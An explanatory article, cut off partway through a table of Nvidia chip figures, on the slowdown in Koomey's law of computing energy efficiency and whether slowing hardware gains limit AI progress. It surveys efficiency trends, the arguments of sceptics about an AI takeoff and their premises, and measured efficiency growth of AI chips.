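# Does the slowdown in Koomey's law limit how fast AI can improve?

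## What Koomey's law says and how it slowed

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations a computer performs per unit of energy doubles at a steady interval. Jonathan Koomey, an American researcher on energy and information technology, and three co-authors found that it doubled about every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. Koomey later reanalyzed the same data and found that after 2000 the doubling took about 2.6 years. AI models need enormous amounts of computation, which uses electricity, so some writers see the slowdown as a reason to think AI cannot improve explosively fast.

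Koomey's law, like Moore's law, describes past progress and is not a law of nature. Moore's law is the better-known observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Other people named the law after Koomey, as the journalist Steve Lohr noted in a New York Times post that Koomey excerpted in *Steve Lohr's NY Times blog highlighted our work*.

A joule is the standard unit of energy. Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules. Engineers often count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a computer's approximate format. Energy efficiency is the number of computations per joule. Since a watt is a joule per second, "FLOP per joule" and "FLOP per second per watt" are the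 same quantity. Supercomputer builders usually quote it in gigaflops per watt, meaning billions of FLOP per joule. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer announced in February 1946, drew 150 kilowatts and performed a few hundred calculations per second, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). That is several hundred joules per calculation. The most efficient supercomputer on the June 2026 rankings performs about 73 billion FLOP per joule. This is roughly thirteen orders of magnitude more operations per joule than ENIAC, though the two machines' operations are not quite alike.

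### The original measurements

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) estimates each machine's efficiency at full load by dividing the number of computations it could perform in an hour by the kilowatt-hours it consumed in that hour. Most of the performance figures came from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who had estimated the speed of more than 200 computers built since 1946. Nordhaus combined several standard test programs to try to reflect the growing complexity of what people ask computers to do. A "computation" in the original law is therefore a composite unit that can't easily be converted into FLOP.

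Power was harder to establish than performance. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009) used only measured power in an earlier version of the work, *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, because, they explained, guessing a machine's power would have added more error than scaling its performance. They found measurements for early machines in surveys from the 1950s and 1960s, and metered many newer ones themselves. A collector of old computers let Koomey meter an Altair 8800, an Apple II and an Osborne 1. The published sample runs from mainframes to laptops and includes 40 machines that Nordhaus had not covered, but it leaves out recent large supercomputers.

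Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period, and every 1.52 years for personal computers alone from 1975 to 2009. Progress was faster in the vacuum-tube era, with a doubling time of 1.35 years. Efficiency then jumped as transistors replaced tubes, and the best and worst machines of 1959 to 1961 differed by a factor of about 100. Progress slowed while computers were built from individually wired transistors. Even so, a single exponential fits the full record closely. In a set of slides, Koomey (2010) gave an R-squared of 0.983 for all computers, which means that a straight line on a logarithmic chart accounts for 98.3% of the variation.

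Based on that fit, Koomey and colleagues described a doubling every year and a half as the long-term industry trend. They expected improvement to continue and thought it could speed up if the industry made efficiency a priority, but the slowdown had already begun about a decade earlier.

### The slowdown after 2000

The evidence for the slowdown was already in the 2011 paper's dataset. Koomey explained in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the paper had not examined the years after 2000 in detail, and that reanalysing the same data gave a doubling time of 2.6 years for that period. An earlier version of the finding, summarised in *Efficiency's brief reprieve* (Koomey, 2015), put it at 2.7 years. A 2016 article in the magazine Electronic Design, by Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD, covers the finding more fully. It adds AMD's figures for its own processors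 from 2008 to 2016, which lie almost exactly on the slower trend line. AMD has an interest in how its processors are seen, but it would presumably have chosen different figures if it wanted to flatter itself.

A single trend line can fit the full data set well despite a slowdown this large, because the resulting shortfall is small compared with the chart's range. Between 2000 and 2009, efficiency would have risen about 53-fold at the old rate and about 11-fold at the new one, a difference of a factor of five. The full chart spans about twelve orders of magnitude, and machines from the same year differ by a factor of two or three anyway, so a factor of five at the right-hand edge barely affects the fit. For any long exponential trend, an excellent fit over sixty years is weak evidence about the most recent ten.

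If efficiency doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. That factor is about 1.56 for a doubling time of 1.57 years and about 1.31 for 2.6 years. Over a decade, the two rates compound to about 83-fold and 14-fold. (Koomey and Naffziger wrote 100-fold and 16-fold because they rounded the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years.) If the slower pace had held from 2000 to 2026, efficiency would have doubled ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold, compared with nearly a hundred-thousandfold at the old pace. The gap between the two trends keeps growing, but efficiency still improves exponentially on the slower one.

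### Why the voltage stopped falling

Chips compute by switching transistors on and off. Nearly all chips today use a silicon technology called CMOS. In CMOS, a logic gate (a small group of transistors that combines ones and zeros) draws almost no power except while its output is changing. The following account of what went wrong comes from the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

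Each time a gate's output changes, current has to charge or discharge the wires and transistors connected to it. The energy this takes is proportional to

C × V²

where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge it takes to raise the voltage by a given step. Shorter wires have less capacitance. Halving C halves the energy, while halving V cuts it to a quarter, so voltage is by far the more valuable of the two.

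In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ. In practice κ was about 1.4 for each generation of chips. Capacitance falls to 1/κ of its old value and the square of the voltage to 1/κ², so the switching energy falls to 1/κ³, a reduction of about 2.7 times. Meanwhile κ² times as many gates, or about twice as many, fit in the same area, and each can switch κ times as fast. The power per unit of area is the product of the three:

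κ² (gates) × κ (switches per second) × 1/κ³ (energy per switch) = 1

Under Dennard scaling, a new chip could have twice the transistors, run 1.4 times as fast and get no hotter than the old one.

Real chips never followed the recipe exactly. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s so that chips would remain compatible with the rest of the machine. Designers also used part of the gain to make chips faster. After adjusting for differences in manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the older i486 but drew 23 times the power, so it used roughly four times as much energy per instruction.

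Leakage ended the arrangement. A transistor that is "off" holds back current with an energy barrier, and engineers call the height of that barrier the threshold voltage. A few electrons in a warm chip always have enough energy to get over the barrier, and their number rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the barrier is lowered. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, the leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts would multiply the leakage by about 100,000.

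By the early 2000s, in the chip generation labelled 90 nanometres, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's total power, and designers nearly stopped lowering the threshold voltage. This largely fixed the supply voltage too, because a transistor's speed depends on the margin between the two voltages, so lowering only the supply slows the chip. Better manufacturing does not remove the problem, because leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature. Refrigerating the chip helps, but the energy and cost usually outweigh the saving, except perhaps in very large computing centres.

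With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors lowers only their capacitance, so energy per switch falls by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of the earlier 2.7. If a generation takes two years, efficiency doubles about every 1.4 years under ideal Dennard scaling and about every four years with no voltage reduction. Koomey's measured doubling times of 1.57 and 2.6 years both lie between these bounds. The comparison is rough, because energy per switch is not energy per computation, but the result makes sense. Before 2000, designers traded some efficiency for speed. Afterwards, voltages still fell slightly, and chipmakers recovered some efficiency by putting several simpler processors, or cores, on each chip instead of one very fast one.

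Dennard scaling cannot account for all of Koomey's law, since the trend began with vacuum tubes. Tube designers wanted to cut power mainly because heat made the tubes fail, and the smaller tubes and lower currents that made machines faster also made them more energy-efficient. Transistors linked speed and efficiency through a different physical mechanism, and that link later weakened.

### Full load and idle time

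All the figures so far describe peak-output efficiency, which is a machine's efficiency at full load. But in Electronic Design, Koomey and Naffziger estimated from a commercial battery-life test that a typical device runs at its computational peak only 1% to 2% of the time. They therefore proposed a second measure, typical-use efficiency, which is the number of computations a machine performs in a year divided by all the electricity it uses that year, including while idle.

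By this measure there had been almost no slowdown. The typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebook processors doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. Servers' typical-use efficiency also doubled every 1.7 years between 2009 and 2016 on an industry test that measures power use at every level of load, while their peak-output efficiency doubled only every 2.9 years. The gains came from power management, such as switching off idle cores and disks and waking them quickly when work arrives. Koomey and Naffziger had to estimate typical-use efficiency for servers by dividing each server's peak performance by its power draw at 10% load, so the 1.7-year figure depends on servers being that idle in typical use.

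How much energy this kind of progress saves depends almost entirely on how busy the machine is. Suppose a server draws 100 watts at full load and 50 watts when idle. If it works 10% of the time, its average draw is 55 watts. Cutting the idle draw to 10 watts lowers that average to 19 watts, so the server does the same work with about a third of the energy, even though the chip is no more efficient at full load. If the server works 90% of the time, the same improvement lowers the average only from 95 watts to 91.

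The slower figure, for peak output, is the relevant one for AI, because AI data centres resemble the busy server. Their chips are expensive, and a training run keeps thousands of them working day and night for weeks or months. Well before the AI boom, Koomey and Naffziger noted in a footnote that large operators such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon had servers that were used much more heavily than those of ordinary companies and whose efficiency was growing at rates comparable to the peak-output trend.

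The idle-time gains were bound to run out, because idle power can't fall below zero. Koomey and Naffziger expected this, and for servers it seems to have happened sooner than they hoped. In *16 Years of SPEC Power*, Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues (2024) analysed 676 results from the same server test. In 2006, an idle server drew on average 70.1% as much power as a fully loaded one. That share fell to 15.7% by 2017, then rose to 25.7% by 2024. The researchers could not identify the cause, but they suspected that as chips gain cores, background tasks running on each core make deep sleep harder to reach. Their data cover only conventional processors, not the accelerators that do most AI work.

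### Supercomputers since 2008

Koomey and Naffziger tracked the trend only to 2016. The best public record of efficiency at full load since then comes from supercomputers, which, like AI data centres, are large and heavily used. Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on High Performance Linpack, a linear-algebra test. The Green500 ranks the same machines by their speed per watt on that test.

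In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey reported that he, Naffziger and Zachary Schmidt had counted each machine once, in the year it started operation, and found that efficiency doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years over a longer period, 2008 to 2023. Their data comprised 9,682 entries from thirty TOP500 lists, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles* (2024). They also found that performance doubled every 1.85 years. Because performance grew faster than efficiency, the machines needed more and more power.

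| Machines and measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth per decade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, full load | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 1.56× | 83× | Koomey and colleagues |
| All types, full load | after 2000 | 2.6 years | 1.31× | 14× | Koomey |
| Servers, full load | 2009–2016 | 2.9 years | 1.27× | 11× | Electronic Design |
| Servers, typical use | 2009–2016 | 1.7 years | 1.50× | 59× | Electronic Design |
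| Supercomputers, full load | 2009–2019 | 2.1 years | 1.39× | 27× | Koomey |
| Supercomputers, maximum efficiency | 2008–2023 | 2.29 years | 1.35× | 21× | Prieto and colleagues |

Estimates of the doubling time at full load after 2000 range from 2.1 to 2.9 years, well above the earlier 1.57. Supercomputers improved somewhat faster than ordinary machines, probably because many switched from conventional processors to graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel and use less energy for each. That switch brings a one-time gain. Progress seemed to catch up with Koomey's original rate for a few years after 2019, which Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, attributed to GPUs and a growing interest in saving energy.

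The Green500 record has hardly improved in recent years. Benhari and colleagues found that it rose from 4.5 gigaflops per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023, doubling roughly every two and a half years, but they noted little improvement in the latest lists they examined. The French machine KAIROS took first place in November 2025 with 73.28 gigaflops per watt (TOP500, 2025) and still held it with that figure in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). That is only 12% above the 2023 record, whereas even the slower version of Koomey's law would have roughly doubled it in that time. The third-place figure rose only from 69.1 gigaflops per watt in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024) to 69.43 in June 2026.

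One reason to be careful about reading this as a second, worse slowdown is that institutions are buying few new machines. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in its main November 2026 ranking, the fewest ever, and no change in the top ten. All three leaders of the June Green500 use the same Nvidia chip, the GH200, so the record partly reflects what supercomputing centres have bought rather than what chipmakers can now build.

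The other reason, which matters more for AI, is that Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs and AI mostly does not. AI chips work largely with shorter, less exact numbers that use less energy per operation, and chipmakers have been designing for that market. Even machines of similar rank can differ greatly in how much they gain from lower precision. LineShine, the Chinese system that became the world's fastest in June 2026, manages about 52 gigaflops per watt on the standard test, against nearly 61 for the American machine El Capitan, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500*. When a test allows lower precision, LineShine speeds up only 3.6 times, while the American machines with accelerators speed up more than nine times. A flat Green500 is therefore rather poor evidence about AI hardware, though it is fair evidence about 64-bit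 computing.

Better data may come from a new database of CPUs and GPUs that Koomey and colleagues at MIT spent two years building. Koomey presented its first results in a keynote on October 16, 2026. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) wrote that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" and supported this with a chart of transistor counts on CPUs from 1975 to 2025. But transistor counts have been a poor guide to efficiency since Dennard scaling ended. Koomey scheduled the database's official release for the supercomputing conference SC26 in November 2026. As of early December, no efficiency results from it appear to be public.

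## The argument that slower hardware means slower AI

Several writers conclude from slowing hardware trends, including Koomey's law, that hardware will hold AI back. They make three different claims: hardware might slow AI progress, set a ceiling that AI can't pass, or rule out an explosion, meaning a burst of sharply accelerating progress. Evidence for one claim may not bear on the others, but participants in the debate often shift between them.

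### Takeoff speed and intelligence explosion

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists these categories alongside a test from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. By that test, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

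At 3% growth a year, roughly the recent world average, the economy takes about 23 years to double. In the takeoff that Christiano calls slow, it doubles in four years, which requires 19% growth a year, far outside the historical record. Someone could therefore believe that hardware rules out Bostrom's fast takeoff and still expect Christiano's slow one.

Economic growth is also an indirect measure of what AI can do. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to Christiano's use of economic growth as a stand-in for takeoff speed. The distinction matters because some of the best-known sceptical arguments are mainly about the economy.

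In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, so progress accelerates sharply. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) classifies explosions by what the AI improves. In a software explosion, AI writes better algorithms. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion, it also builds more of them. The last two might start gradually and become very fast later, so a slow start does not rule out an explosion.

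### Vinding's two models of growth

The philosopher Magnus Vinding made the broadest version of the hardware argument in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021). Vinding noted that information technology had driven much of recent economic growth and that Moore's law was nearing its end. By 2021, the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined were slower than the single fastest would have been if the growth of 1993 to 2013 had continued. Vinding answered the objection that software matters more than hardware by saying that growth in software seems "largely determined by growth in hardware".

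Vinding brought Koomey's law into the argument in 2022, when he listed computations per joule among the measures whose progress had slowed significantly, along with processor clock speeds and the price of disk storage. He wrote that hardware and software had so far advanced together, so slower progress in hardware tentatively suggested slower progress in software.

In the 2022 essay, Vinding relates these trends to a larger disagreement about what "intelligence" means. The word can refer to an individual's cognitive abilities or to the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Constructing a large building requires the second kind, which depends on cranes, steel and supply chains as well as on clever people. Vinding describes two models that differ on how much individual cognitive abilities contribute to the broader ability to achieve goals.

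In the first model, human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to technological progress. Once machines surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks, that bottleneck disappears and the economy might double every few months or weeks. Vinding places Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, close to this view. In the second model, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among many. Even without it, hardware, energy and manufacturing still limit progress, so growth continues roughly along existing trends.

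Vinding prefers the second model, partly because of history. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, while tools and shared knowledge have changed enormously. Computers have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades and have taken over a growing share of research and design work. If thinking were the main bottleneck, he argues, economic growth should have been speeding up. Instead, world growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

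A commenter on the essay attributed much of that decline to slower population growth. This is a problem for Vinding's argument, because in many theories of an explosion, AI adds the researchers that a slowly growing population does not. Vinding agreed that population mattered but thought innovations per person had declined as well. He also asked why machines should replace human work more suddenly in future than they have so far. The historical record can't really settle this, because so far machines have taken over parts of research while people did the rest.

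The same difficulty affects an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, which Vinding uses in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*. Intel designs its processors on computers that contain its earlier ones, so each generation helps build the next, yet the company's growth has slowed. The example is good evidence that a feedback loop need not produce runaway growth. But Intel's loop always included hundreds of human engineers, who did not become faster or more numerous as the chips improved. Vinding answers that even "a million times as many agents" writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy.

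He thinks no single trend is strong evidence against an explosion, but that together they give considerable reason to doubt one. He also told a commenter that the second model does not rule out significantly higher growth. He finds it especially unlikely that growth will exceed 1,000% a year, a rate at which the economy would double about every three months. This view is largely compatible with Christiano's "slow" takeoff.

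Even the combined case is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the trends are not independent. Clock speeds, computations per joule and supercomputer performance all improved more slowly after Dennard scaling failed and chip voltages stopped falling, so treating them as three separate pieces of evidence partly counts the same event three times.

In the most direct reply in the comments, one commenter expected an AI-driven explosion to consist mainly of far more chip factories and mines, together with more efficient software, so it would hardly matter if hardware efficiency had reached its limit. Vinding agreed about the hardware trend but answered that expansion without efficiency gains becomes steadily more expensive, and that past efficiency gains had helped pay for past growth.

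### Arguments from a physical limit

hippke, a user of LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, made a different argument in *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* (2020). An AI winter is a period when progress in AI slows. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information, and hippke estimated that chips in 2020 used about a thousand times that much. As chips approach the limit, the energy needed for a computation stops falling.

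Developers had been getting better results by running known algorithms on more compute, and hippke thought that doubling the compute was often a better choice than working on the algorithm. On this argument, once compute stops getting cheaper, progress has to come from new algorithms, and it slows if people can't find those fast enough to match the gains that compute used to bring. If the trend of the time continued, hippke expected chips to reach the limit in about 20 years, or in 10 with more realistic assumptions about wasted energy.

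However, energy was not yet the main expense. In hippke's example, training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would have cost about $5 million at market prices, including about $350,000 for electricity. Free electricity would have cut the cost by only about 7%, so the argument applies to a later period, when energy is the main cost.

The post says that cheaper power would soften the limit, and that reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, would escape it altogether if anyone could make them practical. One commenter objected that researchers had been improving algorithms all along, and that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was then only three years old. Another expected AI to simply use more power, and estimated that the sunlight falling on the United States could power at least ten thousand times as much computing as the country then used.

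Hippke went further in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* (2021), which rests on two assumptions. The first, which hippke considered 90% likely, is that the Landauer limit holds in practice. The second, which hippke considered 80% likely, is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computation put into it, because splitting work among many processors always wastes some effort and running a processor faster takes disproportionately more power. If both hold, hippke concluded, exponential improvement would probably break down before a "singularity", a point at which AI leaves human ability far behind. The most detailed reply accepted that improvement would break down eventually but questioned why this would happen before a singularity. Neither assumption determines how far above human ability the breakdown would occur.

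Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, tried to answer that question with an equation. They start from the 12 watts a human brain uses and multiply by three factors: how much less efficient computers are than brains, how many brains the AI must match, and by what margin it must exceed them. For the first factor they took a detailed supercomputer simulation of mouse brain tissue, scaled it up to human size and arrived at 27 trillion. An AI three times as capable as one person would then need

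12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × 1 × 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^14 W

which is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Their main estimate, which asks the AI to outdo all eight billion people together, is billions of times higher still.

Nearly all of that total comes from the efficiency factor, which measures the energy needed to simulate a brain's biology, not to match its abilities. Language models write prose and computer programs without simulating cells. Stiefel and Coggan assume that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation, but they acknowledge that leaving out the biological detail might reduce the energy needed by a factor of a thousand. The AI in the equation above would then need about four-fifths of American capacity, which is still an enormous amount but no longer impossible, as they claim the full requirement is. They also limit their conclusion to present computer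 designs.

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers revived the hardware argument in December 2025. He complained that most people who think about superintelligence treat it as an abstract idea and forget that "computation is physical" (*Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025). He later appeared on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) with Dan Fu of the computing company Together AI, and stressed the time and energy needed to move data between memory and processor. Fu argues, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have, and that designing software and hardware together will improve performance by another order of magnitude. That is a good answer to anyone who expects progress to stall soon, but a weaker one to a long-term slowdown, because developers can claim unused capacity only once.

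### The six premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step. Put together, their reasoning rests on six premises:

1. AI chips share the slowdown that Koomey found in computers generally.
2. Total compute cannot outgrow energy efficiency for long, because the money, power and factories for ever more chips run out.
3. Physical limits on efficiency are near.
4. Software gains depend on hardware, because better algorithms either need more compute to run on or need it for the experiments that discover them.
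5. Automated researchers cannot escape that dependence, however many of them there are.
6. AI will not restore fast hardware progress by designing or building chips better than people do.

The second premise starts from the fact that the compute a data centre delivers in a year is its energy use multiplied by its computations per joule. To double compute every year, an operator has to increase energy use by about 29% a year if efficiency improves at Koomey's original pace, and by about 53% at the slower pace after 2000. Slower efficiency growth thus means that energy use has to grow faster for the same growth in compute. The premise also includes the claim that nobody can sustain this faster growth.

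Each of the three conclusions needs a different selection of premises.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | Premises it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress becomes slower | 1, 2 and 4, and also 5 and 6 once AI does the research | 3 |
| AI progress meets a ceiling | 2, 3, 4 and 5, all permanently | 1 and 6 |
| AI progress does not explode | 2, 4, 5 and 6 | 1 and 3 |

The most modest claim is that slower hardware progress makes AI improve more slowly, and it can be partly true. If efficiency supplies only some of the growth in compute, a slowdown in efficiency still reduces that growth, but it is harder to predict by how much. Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* treats training compute as the product of training time, the number of processors, their peak speed and the share of time they spend calculating, and considers what would happen if one of these stalled. In the most pessimistic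 case, slow memory would limit growth in training compute to a factor of 3 by 2030 and 17 by 2040, which Constantin likened to "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released a model of that name in 2025. A version number doesn't measure compute, and Constantin also described ways around the memory problem, but the forecast shows that the trend in one component can be a poor predictor of total compute.

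A limit on how far AI can improve doesn't determine how fast it gets there. Suppose the limit is a thousand times human level, which is about ten doublings away. AI would reach it in 26 years if each doubling took 2.6 years, but in ten months if each took a month. The commenter who answered hippke's second post made the same point, saying that self-improvement that lasted a week and stopped after ten doublings would "definitely" count as the singularity. Davidson and colleagues accept that physical limits exist but think each feedback loop could raise effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching them.

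The argument that all exponential growth eventually levels off has the same gap. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, by a writer trained in computational neuroscience, points out that real growth usually follows an S-shaped curve and lists compute, algorithms and data among the things that will flatten it. But the early part of an S-curve is nearly exponential and can be very steep. One commenter agreed that growth would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human level, whereas the writer expected it to level off at about the level of an extremely intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows. The writer also conceded that the section on algorithms was the weakest.

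A ceiling would prevent an explosion only if it lay close to the level at which AI begins to improve itself. Otherwise the sceptic must rule out each route that Davidson and colleagues describe. Premises 4 and 5 address better software, premise 6 addresses better chip designs, and premise 2 addresses building more chips. Premise 1, the slowdown in Koomey's law, is not strictly needed here, because even at the original pace efficiency grew at a steady exponential rate, and an explosion requires the rate itself to rise. The slowdown is still indirect evidence for premise 6, since it suggests that further hardware gains have become harder to find, perhaps for automated engineers as well as human ones.

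## How fast AI chips are gaining efficiency

Going by Nvidia's data sheets, the efficiency of its best AI chips doubled every 1.57 years between 2007 and 2025, exactly the pace of the original Koomey's law. These figures contradict the first premise of the hardware argument, that AI chips share the slowdown Koomey found in computers generally. Other measurements show slower growth, and the slowest rate is about the same as that of ordinary computers since 2000. Much of the difference comes from a few large gains that chipmakers could make only once.

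### Five measurements

The 1.57-year figure comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The MIT researchers gathered the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs and fitted an exponential trend to the fastest chip of each year. They divided each chip's theoretical top speed in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, by its thermal design power, the amount of heat its cooling has to remove. FP16 speed per watt grew 55.4% a year, and the trend across all 102 GPUs was nearly the same. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, grew only 19.4% a year per watt.

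*Energy Efficiency of Servers* (Coroamă, Dumbravă and colleagues, 2025), a report for an international energy-efficiency programme, includes other makers' GPUs and Google's own AI chips (TPUs). It averages the efficiency of the chips released each year instead of taking the best. That average rose from 36.5 billion FLOP per joule in 2014 to about 2,019 billion in 2024, or 49% a year. The yearly averages are uncertain because some rest on very few chips, but the gap with general-purpose servers is large, since those improved only 26% a year by the report's main test.

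*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports even slower growth, about 40% a year. The estimate is based on Epoch AI's database of more than 180 AI chips, compiled mainly from data sheets. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which means growth of only 29% a year. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in about two years. The overview's example is closer to 29%. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, which is growth of 32% a year.

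Whole AI supercomputers have become more efficient at about that rate too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the leading systems' computing speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, while their power needs doubled every year. Their efficiency therefore grew by a factor of roughly 1.25 to 1.3 a year.

The highest figure comes from the chipmaker AMD, which announced in August 2026 that the efficiency of its AI systems had risen about fourfold since 2024, or roughly 100% a year. AMD compared a 2026 rack, or cabinet of connected servers, with a rack of its 2024 equipment, using a formula that combines computing speed, memory, networking and power. It used modelled estimates where it had no final performance data for the 2026 rack, so the fourfold gain is partly a forecast. AMD also has a commercial interest in reporting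 a large gain.

AMD's goal is a 20-fold efficiency gain by 2030. Getting there from fourfold would take gains of about 50% a year, so AMD's plan implies slower progress from here. If it meets the goal, AMD says, about two racks in 2030 would do the work of 570 in 2024 with a twentieth of the electricity. Each new rack would then do 285 times the work of an old one while drawing about 14 times the power. The drop from 570 racks to two would therefore come nearly as much from packing more power into each rack as from efficiency.

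| Measurement | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Nvidia GPU of each year, FP16 | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.57 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Average data-centre GPU or TPU, FP16 | 2014–2024 | 49% | 1.7 years | Coroamă and colleagues |
| Leading AI chips | to 2024 | 40% | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |
| Whole AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 25–30% | 2.6–3.1 years | Pilz and colleagues, summarised by Epoch AI |
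| AMD racks, partly modelled | 2024–2026 | 100% | 1 year | AMD |

### Shorter numbers and matrix units

Neural networks add up thousands of small products, so a slight error in each one matters little. This has let AI developers move from 32-bit numbers (FP32) to FP16 and then to FP8 and FP4. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, because the circuits are smaller and each number takes half the memory. Fewer bits also reduce accuracy. Four bits can represent at most 16 different values, so developers give each small block of FP4 numbers a shared scaling factor to keep them in a useful range.

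The other large gain came from matrix units, circuits that do only the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per step. Nvidia's first matrix units, called Tensor Cores, multiplied two 4×4 tables of numbers and added a third in a single step, which amounts to 64 multiplications and 64 additions. This saves energy because the chip uses less of it per calculation to fetch instructions and move numbers around. Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores in the V100 in December 2017. Coroamă and colleagues calculated that the V100 performed 417 billion FLOP per joule in FP16, more than five times the 75 billion of the P100 from a year and a half earlier.

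The 55% trend includes both changes. Nvidia's chips had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 speeds for earlier chips. They estimate that FP16 hardware and Tensor Cores together raised performance roughly tenfold.

Nvidia's C870, from 2007, performed about 2 billion FLOP per joule, and the B200 performs 2,250 billion, roughly 1,100 times as many. Without the tenfold jump, the improvement is about 110-fold in 17 years. That is 32% a year, or a doubling every two and a half years, almost exactly the slower pace that Koomey found for ordinary computers after 2000. The calculation is rough, since the tenfold figure is itself an estimate and describes speed, not speed per watt. But it suggests that the slowdown in underlying progress affected AI chips too, and that the tenfold jump made up for it.

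The MIT researchers had a good reason to include the leap. Matrix units and ordinary cores compete for space on a chip, so adding more of one leaves less room for the other, and buyers do get the extra speed. Epoch AI's growth rates for computing speed are lower partly because it tracks the two separately and partly because its data cover a wider mix of chips, including many that AI companies seldom use. An earlier Epoch AI study, from 2023, found efficiency growth of only 26% to 29% a year. Coroamă and colleagues attribute that to its earlier period, the gaming GPUs in its sample and differences in number format.

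"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives an even more flattering rate. In the version Nvidia presented in 2024, the speed of its AI chips rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP per second for the P100 to 20,000 trillion for the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate this as 138% a year and object that it mixes number formats. The P100 figure is for FP16 and the B200 figure is for FP4, which accounts for a factor of four. The B200 figure also relies on sparsity, a method of skipping zeros that doubles the advertised speed but works only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. The B200 also uses about four times as much power as the P100. Dividing out these three factors leaves a gain in FP16 efficiency of about 30-fold, of which a factor of more than five came with the V100.

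Nvidia's claims have since become much larger, as in the Wccftech headline *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. Yet the highest advertised speed of a single Rubin GPU, Nvidia's 2026 chip, is only about 2,600 times that of the P100. Nearly all the rest of the claimed gain must come from comparing bigger systems or from something other than the chip's arithmetic.

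### The same chips at fixed and falling precision

The effect of number formats is easiest to see in successive chips from one company. The table below gives each chip's advertised speed, without sparsity, divided by its rated power.

| Nvidia chip | Year | FP16, trillion FLOP per joule | Shortest floating-point format, trillion FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.075 | 0.075 (FP16) |
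| V100 | 2017 | 0.42 | 0.42 (FP16) |
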